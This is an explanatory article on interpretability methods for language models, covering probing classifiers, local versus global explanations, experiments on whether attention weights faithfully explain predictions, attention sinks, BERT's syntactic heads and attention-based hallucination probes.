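# Probing classifiers as global explanations of attention and hidden states in language models

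## What a probe is, and what makes an explanation local or global

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a neural network's internal states, without changing the network. If a probe can tell singular nouns from plural ones using only the numbers that a language model computes in its sixth layer, then those numbers carry information about grammatical number. The model's output would not reveal that the sixth layer contains this information. Researchers have used probes since about 2015, first to study what networks learn about grammar and meaning, and later also to detect things like hidden triggers in a model's training.

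Surveys of explainability, the field that tries to describe how models work in terms people can follow, usually classify probing as a global explanation. They classify a picture of attention weights, which show how a model draws on the words of one sentence, as a local explanation. How much we can infer from the label "global" depends on what a probe measures.

### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which can be words or fragments of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). A lookup table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then revises in turn. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer.

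The revisions add information from the context. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text.

Attention heads move information between tokens, and each layer has several of them. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state of token $i$ as it enters the layer. A head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. The attention weight that the head assigns to token $j$ when it updates token $i$ is

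$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum runs over every token that $i$ may draw on; in a model that writes from left to right, these are the token itself and the ones before it. The weights for one token lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A text of $T$ tokens therefore yields a $T \times T$ table for each head, its attention map.

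The head then uses the weights to mix the values, and a fourth matrix turns the mixture into the head output:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to $h_i$. It then adds the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and the result is the hidden state passed to the next layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) give equivalent equations, and both omit the normalisation steps for simplicity.

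The token with the largest attention weight may not contribute the most to a head's output. Suppose a head assigns weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens whose values, after multiplication by $W_O$, are $(0.1, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$. The first token contributes 0.09 to the first coordinate of the output, while the second contributes 0.5. Someone who looked only at the attention map would misidentify the main source of the head's output.

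### How researchers train a probe

The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a property and collect labelled examples. For grammatical number, these are sentences whose nouns carry the label "singular" or "plural". The labels come from human annotators or from an existing automatic tagger.
2. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the later steps can alter its parameters.
3. Run the examples through the model and record the hidden states at one layer. For a property of a word, record that word's state. For a property of a whole sentence, take the state of one token (often the last) or average over all of them.
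4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the recorded state. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which means that it forms a weighted sum of the state's coordinates for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities.
5. Test the classifier on examples that played no part in the fitting.

Researchers often repeat steps 3 to 5 at every layer and compare the scores. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the score as a function of the probe, the model, the data that trained the model and the data that trained the probe. A figure such as "87.8 per cent at layer 6" therefore depends on the probe and both sets of training data as well as on layer 6.

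Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the linear "probe" its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

As a toy example, suppose that hidden states at some layer have just two coordinates. Two singular nouns have the states $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$, and two plural nouns have $(-1, 1)$ and $(-2, 0)$. A linear probe can score each state by subtracting 0.5 from its first coordinate, and classify the noun as singular if the score is positive. The singular nouns score 1.5 and 2.5 and the plural nouns score $-1.5$ and $-2.5$, so the probe classifies all four correctly. It doesn't use the second coordinate, which takes the values 1 and 0 once in each group and so doesn't help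 distinguish them.

Four correct answers on the fitting data mean very little, though. There are 16 ways to assign two labels to these four points, and a straight line can reproduce 14 of them. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, a linear probe would still have a seven in eight chance of fitting them perfectly. This is why step 5 tests the probe on held-out data, and why later researchers added control tasks with random labels. The held-out data might include a singular noun at $(1, 4)$, which the toy probe scores at 0.5 and classifies correctly, and a plural noun at $(0.7, 0)$, which it scores at 0.2 and misclassifies.

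If the probe does well on many held-out nouns, this shows that the layer's first coordinate separates singular from plural across nouns like the ones sampled. The finding is about the layer rather than any particular sentence, and it does not explain any particular output.

A table of attention weights, by contrast, describes one head on one sentence. Suppose a model is given the words "The keys to the cabinet" and predicts "are" as the next word. At the final token, one of its heads assigns 0.7 to "keys", 0.2 to "cabinet" and 0.1 to the other three tokens together. These weights suggest that the model predicted "are" because it took the verb's number from "keys" and not from the nearer noun, but they don't show whether the head does the same in "The dogs near the gate". The probe applies across sentences and can place the state of "keys" on the plural side of the line, but this doesn't show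 whether that state had any effect on the prediction of "are".

### Local and global explanations

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) build their survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models*, on the contrast between local and global explanations. They define a local explanation as one that shows how a model makes a prediction for a specific input, and a global explanation as one that gives a broad understanding of how the model works. They add that global explanations are meant to show what individual components, such as neurons and hidden layers, have encoded.

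The term "global explanation" covers two rather different aims: explaining what a layer encodes and explaining how the model works overall. A probe can help with the first. The second also requires explaining what later layers do with the encoded information, which a classifier trained on a single frozen layer cannot show.

The survey covers attention under both local and global explanation. Zhao and colleagues list visualisations, scores that combine attention weights with gradients, and probing as attention-based explanations under the local heading, but they discuss probing in the global part because researchers usually use it to learn global explanations. So a heatmap of one head on one sentence counts as local, while a classifier fitted to the same head's maps over many sentences counts as global. *From Understanding to Utilization* (Luo and Specia, 2024) divides the field in much the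 same way, placing the analysis of attention weights under local analysis and probing under global analysis, next to work that reverse-engineers a model's internal algorithms.

Scope is probably better treated as a property of claims than of methods, although the taxonomy sorts methods. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that some methods explain both a model's general behaviour and single predictions. Attention weights averaged over ten thousand sentences support a claim about what a head generally does. A trained probe applied to one new sentence gives a reading for that sentence.

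Even a global explanation covers only a limited range of inputs. The toy probe supports a claim about nouns like those in its data. If all the sentences came from English newspapers, a claim about French or poetry is a guess until somebody tests it. Studies therefore need to state the range of inputs their explanation covers, and they do not always do so.

Calling an explanation global also does not make it more faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the model's output. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain even the one prediction they accompany. This problem partly carries over to probes trained on attention patterns. Barez and colleagues point out that such probes may miss causally important information, since the patterns themselves may not be causal.

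### Three different things called attention

"Probing attention" can mean several things, and the surveys do not always distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues cite work that trains classifiers to recognise patterns in attention maps and then removes some heads to make the model more efficient. Luo and Specia cite work that trains linear classifiers on the activations of attention heads to predict whether a statement is true. These classifiers were highly accurate for a small group of heads, mostly in the early to middle layers. Both surveys classify their example as global probing of attention heads, although the two sets of classifiers take very different inputs.

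An attention-map probe receives attention weights, or quantities computed from them, and can detect where a head draws information from. A probe on head outputs also receives information about what the attended tokens contain. Suppose a head assigns 0.7 to the subject noun in both "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and its other weights are also identical. No probe on those weights can recover the noun's grammatical number, because the two maps are the same. A probe on the head output may recover it easily, because the value vectors of "key" and "keys" differ. A probe's failure on the weights therefore wouldn't show whether the head carries number.

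The third object is not part of the language model at all. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes "attention probes" that read hidden states and learn for themselves how to combine the tokens of a text. With a single head, such a probe computes a weight for each token $t$ and then a weighted sum:

$$a_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t(u \cdot h_t + c\,t), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_t a_t V h_t$$

The vector $u$, the position term $c$ and the matrix $V$ are all part of the probe. The probe gives each token one weight, whereas a transformer's attention head gives one to each pair of tokens. It doesn't use the language model's own attention weights. The weighting is meant to avoid a choice between using the last token and averaging over all tokens.

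A clearer name is attention-pooled probe. The confusion matters in practice because people can inspect these weights too. When EleutherAI trained probes on the states of two small models from Google's open Gemma family, the probe for a dataset of biographies put its weight on words related to gender. This shows which hidden states helped the probe with its task, but not that Gemma itself attends to those words.

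### Decoded, represented, used

If the noun probe passes every test, we might make three claims of different strength: that an outside classifier can decode grammatical number from the layer, that the layer represents number, and that the model uses this information to produce its output.

Probes directly address the claim of decoding, which can be stated in terms of mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: $I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, where $H$ is entropy, the average surprise at a variable's value. In the toy data, half the nouns are singular, so the uncertainty about number is one bit. Knowing the first coordinate removes all of this uncertainty, while knowing the second removes none.

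A linear probe detects only the information that a weighted sum can extract. In the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied, a deeper layer could not hold more information about the picture than the layer before it, yet linear probes did better with depth. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block. So when a linear probe scores low on a property, the layer may still hold that property in a form the probe cannot extract.

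Representation asks for more, and philosophers have tried to say how much more. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, that is, behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
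- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. It represents only the streets, because its owner uses it to navigate and does nothing that depends on the ink. A probe trained on enough maps could decode information about both the streets and the ink.

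On this account, representation already involves some use, so the third claim is mostly about what the representation is used for. Yetman compares the four conditions with Harding's earlier (2023) proposal, which ties representation to a particular task. On Harding's proposal, the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Yetman drops the tie to a task, since a map of Toronto should help to explain any trip across the city, not just one route. But then a model may represent number and rely on it for verb agreement without using it to judge whether a film review is positive, so a claim about use must specify the output.

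A model can also use part of a hidden state without using it as a representation, just as someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map is using the map, but not as a map. Suppose we change the first coordinate of "keys" from $-2$ to $3$ in the toy layer. If the model's output then changes from "are" to "is", the model was using the coordinate as a marker of number. If the output becomes gibberish, it depended on the coordinate somehow, but that is poor evidence that the coordinate stood for number. Showing representation in Yetman's sense would require finding the sensible change more widely, for instance in a later pronoun that switches from "they" to "it".

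Researchers use these words loosely. Belinkov found that they often take good probe performance as a sign of "quality", "readability" or "usability" without defining the term. Barez and colleagues accept "P is encoded" as a proper conclusion from a probe but reject "the model uses P", so their "encoded" means roughly what "decodable" means here. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the gap between encoding and use as a general problem for probing, because the method relies on how activity correlates with the world, not on the activity's effects later in the system. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), which borrows from neuroscience, accepts "can we decode Y?" as a legitimate question in its own right. Researchers asking only that question can use as powerful a classifier as they like, but the answer will not establish how the network encodes Y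 or whether anything downstream could use it.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed the gap between what a model encodes and what it uses in experiments. Its probes recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task. In a synthetic setting, the models encoded a property that the experimenters had scattered through the data as random noise.

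## Experiments on attention weights as explanations of single predictions

An attention head may give a word a weight of 0.7 without that word being largely responsible for the prediction, just as a probe may find information that the model does not use. In 2019, several groups tested whether attention weights explain single predictions. They used networks simple enough that they could overwrite the weights and see whether the prediction changed.

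### Correlations, shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) name two properties that attention weights should have if they faithfully explain predictions. The weights should correlate with other measures of word importance. Different weights should also produce different predictions, because otherwise the alternative weights would explain the same prediction equally well.

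Their main model is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word in both directions. It gives each word $t$ a hidden state $h_t$ that may carry information about the whole text. A single attention layer then assigns each word one weight $\alpha_t$, and the output is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. This is much like the attention-pooled probe described earlier, except that here the weights are part of the model under study.

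Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly and the attention weights are held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.1 means they agree on 55 per cent, which is barely better than chance.

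The table gives average correlations with the attention weights. A range covers the two classes of a dataset.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
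| Hospital summaries (diabetes or not) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging encoder computes each word's state from that word alone, and only the attention layer combines information from different words. Its much higher correlations suggest that the recurrent encoder is the main cause of the problem. In the recurrent encoder, a weight on the state at "waste" applies both to "waste" and to whatever the network has carried over from other words.

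A long text has many unimportant words, and their ranking is mostly noise, which could lower $\tau$. Jain and Wallace accept this shortcoming, but noise should also have lowered the correlation between the gradient and leave-one-out measures, and those two generally correlated considerably better with each other than either did with attention. The attention weights might still pick out the same few top words as the other measures. It is also unclear how high the correlation should be, since gradients are not a ground truth either.

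To test the second property, they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. The median change in output was often small, even for texts where one word had a large weight. They then searched for adversarial weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals.

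"Attention is not Explanation" uses as its main example a film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a score of 0.01, a confident negative, with a large attention weight on "waste". An adversarial search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. A reader shown a heatmap of those weights would conclude that "was" made the review negative. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

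The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the output, probably because a few words in the summary are near-conclusive evidence of the diagnosis.

### Why the prediction can survive a change of weights

Because the weights add up to 1, the score in the equation above is a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would receive alone:

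$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

Suppose the recurrent network has spread the information that the review is negative across all its states, so that every state scores $-4.6$. Then any set of attention weights gives $-4.6$, a probability of 0.01. If instead "waste" scored $-10$ and all other words scored 0, moving all the weight from "waste" to "was" would raise the probability from almost 0 to 0.5.

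In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found that real recurrent networks can resemble the first case. In the film-review sentence they plotted, the hidden states of most words, including neutral ones, each gave nearly the final prediction on their own. They also trained networks with a penalty on the distance between each word's hidden state and its input vector. Shuffling the attention weights on film-review sentences lowered F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by 5.0 points in the ordinary network and 18.0 points in the penalised one. With unshuffled weights, the penalty lowered F1 only from 84.2 to 83.5.

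So whether the weights matter to a prediction depends partly on how the network was trained, not just on having an attention layer. This does not show that the penalised network's weights are faithful. Tutek and Šnajder say that the method is not foolproof, and most of the datasets had no human annotations of which words should matter.

### The reply: attention is not *not* explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but criticized the adversarial weights. They objected that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the layer that computes them and then chose new weights separately for each text. For a review of 179 words, the search can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output, so its success isn't surprising. But no trained model had produced the weights it found. They also argued that attention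 can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

They ran four tests on the binary classification tasks.

**Uniform weights.** They trained networks that had to give every word the same weight. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They dropped the last two datasets because, if a task doesn't need attention, altering the weights reveals little about whether attention explains anything. The newsgroup posts also had the lowest correlations in the table above. But the lack of need for attention can't fully explain low correlations, because the news articles had correlations of about 0.4.

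"Attention is not not Explanation" reports training eight networks that differed only in their random seeds, to measure how much attention weights vary without adversarial training. On film-review sentences, the weights changed little between seeds, so it is notable that an adversary could produce very different ones. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied widely between seeds, so very different adversarial weights are less impressive.

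**Weights as guides.** They took the weights from a trained recurrent network and imposed them on a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
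| Recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary in the last row is a complete network that has to compute its own attention weights for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it to match the original network's predictions while moving its weights away from the original ones, with a parameter to balance the two aims. On full film reviews, one such network reached an F1 of 0.906 and its output differed from the original by 0.014 on average, while its weights were more than half the maximum distance from the original ones. But moving the weights further reduced the match between predictions more than the text-by-text search had suggested, and the adversary's weights were poor guides on every task except anaemia.

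These results refute the idea that learned weights are arbitrary, and they weaken the case for treating weights found separately for each text as equally good explanations. They do not refute the weak correlations. They also confirm that a network can make nearly the same predictions with quite different weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter say should make anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation hesitate.

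The guide test is perhaps Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence in favour of attention. It shows that the weights pick out words that are informative about the task, since another model can perform better with them. This is slightly different from faithfulness, because the recurrent network could assign a high weight to an informative word and still base its output on information spread across all the other states. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which a person would find reasonable, from faithful ones, and the dispute is partly about which kind is wanted.

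### Erasing what the attention layer receives

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether the weights identify the important hidden states among those entering the attention layer, a weaker requirement than identifying the important words in the original text. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and ran the final classifier again. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, erasing the largest leaves 0.6 and 0.4.

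The first experiment compared the effect of erasing the state with the highest attention weight to that of erasing a random one. Erasing the top state usually changed the output probabilities more, which supports using attention as an explanation. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the two states' weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models that attend over sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 per cent of test documents. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since several sentences in a post about sport can each be enough to identify its topic.

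They therefore erased states in order of ranked importance until the predicted class changed. The better the ranking, the fewer erasures this should take. Ranking by attention weight generally beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight often did better. In every model whose encoder mixes context, the gradient ranking took fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Many predictions changed only after a large fraction of the states had been erased, so even a correct ranking would give an unwieldy explanation.

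Without an encoder, predictions changed after far fewer erasures, and attention weights did about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging encoder. In both cases, attention weights are more informative about words when the states they weight do not contain information from other words.

### Attention in transformers

These experiments mostly used recurrent networks with one attention layer just before the output. Serrano and Smith warn that multi-headed attention and self-attention might behave differently. In a transformer, information can also bypass a head, because the layer adds the head's output to the existing hidden state, so the 2019 figures may not hold for transformers. The underlying problem remains, though, since every layer after the first attends to states that earlier layers have already mixed.

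*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early and widely used transformer, on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Some heads tracked particular grammatical relations, but over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token, a marker that BERT's input format places after each piece of text. This token occurs twice in a passage of about 128 tokens, so it would get about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly.

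Clark and colleagues suggest that heads attend to the separator when their usual function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. The separator does not seem to collect information about the passage for other heads to read, because more than 90 per cent of its own attention went to the two separators rather than to the rest of the passage. From layer 5 onwards, the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to the attention weights on the separator was also very small, so small changes to them would hardly have changed the output. A heatmap of such a head would therefore highlight a token even though small changes in the attention to it had little effect on the prediction.

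Even when a highly weighted token affects the prediction, it may make that prediction less likely. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction. For example, a review might praise the "good service" but call the food "horrible garbage". If a model classifies the review as negative, both phrases may have large weights, even though the praise made that prediction less likely.

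Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the input with the largest weight counts against the model's prediction. They removed that input and counted a violation if the model's confidence in its prediction rose. Their models included two transformers that answer questions about images, VisualBERT and LXMERT. For raw attention in LXMERT, the violation rate was about 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative while the weight cannot, reduced the rate on one set of image questions from 40 to 6 per cent. The exact rates are uncertain because removing an input can produce an example unlike the training data, although Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing it.

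### Attention sinks in newer language models

BERT's separator was an early case of a general pattern, the attention sink, in which a token draws a large share of attention although it carries little information. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review over 200 studies of sinks and report that the first token receives the highest weight in 98 per cent of heads in widely used language models such as LLaMA. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant, the weight must still be assigned to some token, and the first is available from every later position.

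Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured how much attention Meta's Llama 3.1 models give to the marker at the beginning of the text. In a typical prompt to the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, this marker received almost 80 per cent of attention. The share of attention heads that gave it an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion.

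A large weight on the attention sink typically adds little to the head's output, because the sink's value vector is small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. The token still draws attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Barbero and colleagues show the effect in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and the apostrophe has the largest value vector. Otherwise the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the smallest value vector, so the hidden state stays almost unchanged.

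Sinks are still important. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first place and then removed it at test time, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. They argue that the sink keeps heads from mixing tokens too much. Without it, the weight moves to other tokens, and a small change such as replacing "greatest" with "best" disturbs far more of the hidden states. The weight on a sink can therefore matter a great deal even though the token itself contributes almost nothing, and a heatmap doesn't separate these two kinds of importance.

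Sinks also vary with the model. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found them on language tags and punctuation in a translation system, and recommends filtering out these tokens before any analysis of the weights. Filtering helps with comparing content words, but it can make a mostly inactive head appear to attend strongly to one of them. If a head gives 0.95 to the sink, 0.04 to "keys" and 0.01 to "cabinet", removing the sink and rescaling raises the weight on "keys" to 0.8.

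Some recent models largely avoid attention sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that can shrink a head's output directly, and its models had no attention sink. Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next as a model with such gates, and GPT-OSS as one that uses a learned bias to absorb spare attention. This removes one source of misleading heatmaps, but the weights still leave out the size and content of the value vectors.

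### Why averaging does not make an explanation global

Averaging heatmaps over many texts can establish global facts about the attention weights themselves, such as BERT's preference for the separator. But it only removes errors that differ randomly from text to text. If a head regularly gives its largest weight to a token with a small value vector, as in the earlier example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average over ten thousand texts will still rank that token first.

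Averages can also hide what a head does. Suppose 2 per cent of positions have an apostrophe, and the apostrophe head in Gemma gives the sink a weight of 0.05 at those positions and 0.95 everywhere else. Its average weight on the sink is 0.93, so the head looks idle, even though it performs its whole function at the apostrophes. Similarly, a word can have the same high weight in every text while supporting the prediction in half of them and opposing it in the other half, and the average won't show the difference.

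A more basic difficulty is that the fifth word of one sentence has no particular relation to the fifth word of another. To average attention maps from different texts, researchers must first decide which entries correspond. This is easy for the separator or "the previous token". For "the subject of this verb", someone has to label the subjects and verbs, and researchers can then test how well the weights predict those labels on new sentences.

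## Classifiers trained on attention maps and head outputs

### Single heads as parsers

Linguists have labelled large collections of sentences with grammatical relations, mostly to train automatic parsers. In the usual scheme, every word except one has a single parent. In "She read the book", for example, "read" is the parent of "She" and "book", and "book" is the parent of "the". (Linguists call the parent the word's "head", which would be confusing here.)

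Clark and colleagues used labelled sentences from the Wall Street Journal to test all 144 of BERT's attention heads. They treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. Given a word, the head's prediction is the other word that gets the most attention from it. They tested predictions from a word to its syntactic parent and from the parent to the word. BERT splits about 8 per cent of words into several tokens, so they added up the attention going to a word's tokens and averaged the attention coming from them.

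The baseline for each head is a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, because position alone is often a good guide to grammar. For direct objects, the best rule picks the word two places to the left of the object. This finds the verb in "read the book" but not in "read the old book". The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of the relations.

| Relation | Best single head | Best fixed distance |
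|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the book") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb ("read the book") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object ("in the book") | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun ("book shop") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb ("She read") | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The object head clearly does more than attend to the word two positions back. The classifier has no parameters to fit, so it could not have learned grammar from the labels. The labels only helped to choose the best head and direction out of 288 options. This choice inflates the score slightly, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points on such a common relation. By contrast, the score of 70.4 for noun modifiers means very little, because always choosing the next word does just as well.

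One head also did fairly well at coreference, the task of linking a phrase such as "the company" to an earlier mention of the same thing. It identified a correct earlier mention 65 per cent of the time. Choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was correct 52 per cent of the time, and a small system of hand-written rules was correct 69 per cent of the time.

*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) also found that no head was good at grammar in general, either in the larger version of BERT, which has 384 heads, or in RoBERTa, a model of the same design trained for longer. Some heads did specialise in particular grammatical relations. BERT's best head for direct objects scored 86.4 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for always choosing the word at a fixed distance and 12.9 per cent for the best head in a network with random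 weights. (These scores ignore which of the two words is the parent.) The specialised heads were weaker in RoBERTa, whose best head for direct objects scored 69.3 per cent, so a score for one model may not hold even for a closely related one.

Htut and colleagues then tried to extract a complete parse of each sentence from a single head. They treated the attention weights as the strengths of links between words and computed the tree with the greatest total strength. The trees were not much better than those produced by simply linking neighbouring words in a chain, even though they gave the method the root of the correct tree. Htut and colleagues concluded that reading attention weights directly may not reveal much of the grammar that BERT is known to learn.

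### Combining the heads

That conclusion applies to heads taken one at a time. If one head tracks objects and another tracks determiners, a parser would need both. Clark and colleagues therefore trained an attention-map probe that combines all 144 heads. For a word $j$, it gives each other word $i$ a probability of being the parent:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k A^k_{ij} + u_k A^k_{ji}\Big)$$

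Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$. The probe learns only the weights $w_k$ and $u_k$, two for each head. Suppose it gives a weight of 5 to the attention from a word to its candidate parent in the determiner head, and 0 to everything else. If the attention from "the" in that head is 0.8 to "book" and 0.1 to "read", their scores are 4 and 0.5. With only these two candidates, "book" gets a probability of 0.97.

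The weakness of this probe is that a head's weight is the same for every pair of words, so the determiner head has as much influence on the parent of "book" as on the parent of "the". A second version computes each head's weight from the two words involved, using GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors that do not depend on context. It can then rely on the determiner head when the word is "the" and on other heads when it is not. The results on held-out sentences were:

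| Input to the classifier | Words with the correct parent (%) |
|---|---|
| None (always choose the next word) | 26 |
| Word vectors and attention maps from BERT with random weights | 30 |
| Word vectors and distances, no attention | 58 |
| Attention maps alone | 61 |
| Attention maps and word vectors | 77 |

A classifier given only the words in a sentence and the distances between them finds the correct parent for 58% of words, and adding BERT's attention maps raises this to 77%. The comparison isn't exact, because the classifier without attention is a small neural network with a different structure.

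In the second probe, word vectors affect the score only by multiplying attention weights, so the 30 per cent does not measure what word vectors achieve alone. If attention were perfectly uniform, the part of the score that depends on the word $j$ would be the same for every candidate and would cancel out. The probe could then learn that verbs are often parents, but not that "the" usually belongs to a noun. The random network still shows that the trained maps contain something that BERT's architecture alone does not provide.

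The probe on BERT's hidden states described in the next section scored 80 on a related measure that ignores direction. Clark and colleagues infer from the similar scores that the hidden states contain little more syntactic information than the attention maps, although they note the scores are not directly comparable.

These findings are global because they cover many sentences and concern what BERT's heads have learned. Clark and colleagues knew of Jain and Wallace's objections to attention as an explanation, and replied that they were "seeking to understand information learned by the models" rather than to explain predictions. If a head has learned a grammatical relation, they consider this important even if the model does not always use that head in a later task. This seems right to me only if "learned" implies nothing about use.

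### The lookback ratio

More recent attention-map probes predict properties of the model's own output, most often whether it is hallucinated. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied cases where a model produces details that a document in its prompt does not support. They suspected that this happens when the model attends too little to the document and too much to what it has just written.

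Suppose that the prompt has $N$ tokens and the model has generated $M$ tokens so far. If a head assigns a total weight of $c$ to the prompt and $g$ to the generated tokens, its lookback ratio is

$$LR = \frac{c/N}{c/N + g/M}$$

The ratio compares average attention per token, so it can differ a lot from the share of attention that goes to the prompt. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on 100 prompt tokens and 0.4 on 10 generated tokens, the averages are 0.006 and 0.04, and the ratio is 0.13. Once the model has generated 40 tokens, the same split gives averages of 0.006 and 0.01 and a ratio of 0.375. A head that spreads its attention evenly across all tokens always has a ratio of 0.5.

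Chuang and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024 heads and so one ratio per head for each generated token. They averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression, a linear probe with two classes, to predict whether the stretch was supported or hallucinated. The data were 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about given passages. GPT-4o labelled the hallucinated parts, and its labels agreed with human judgements in 97 per cent of a sample of 70 summaries.

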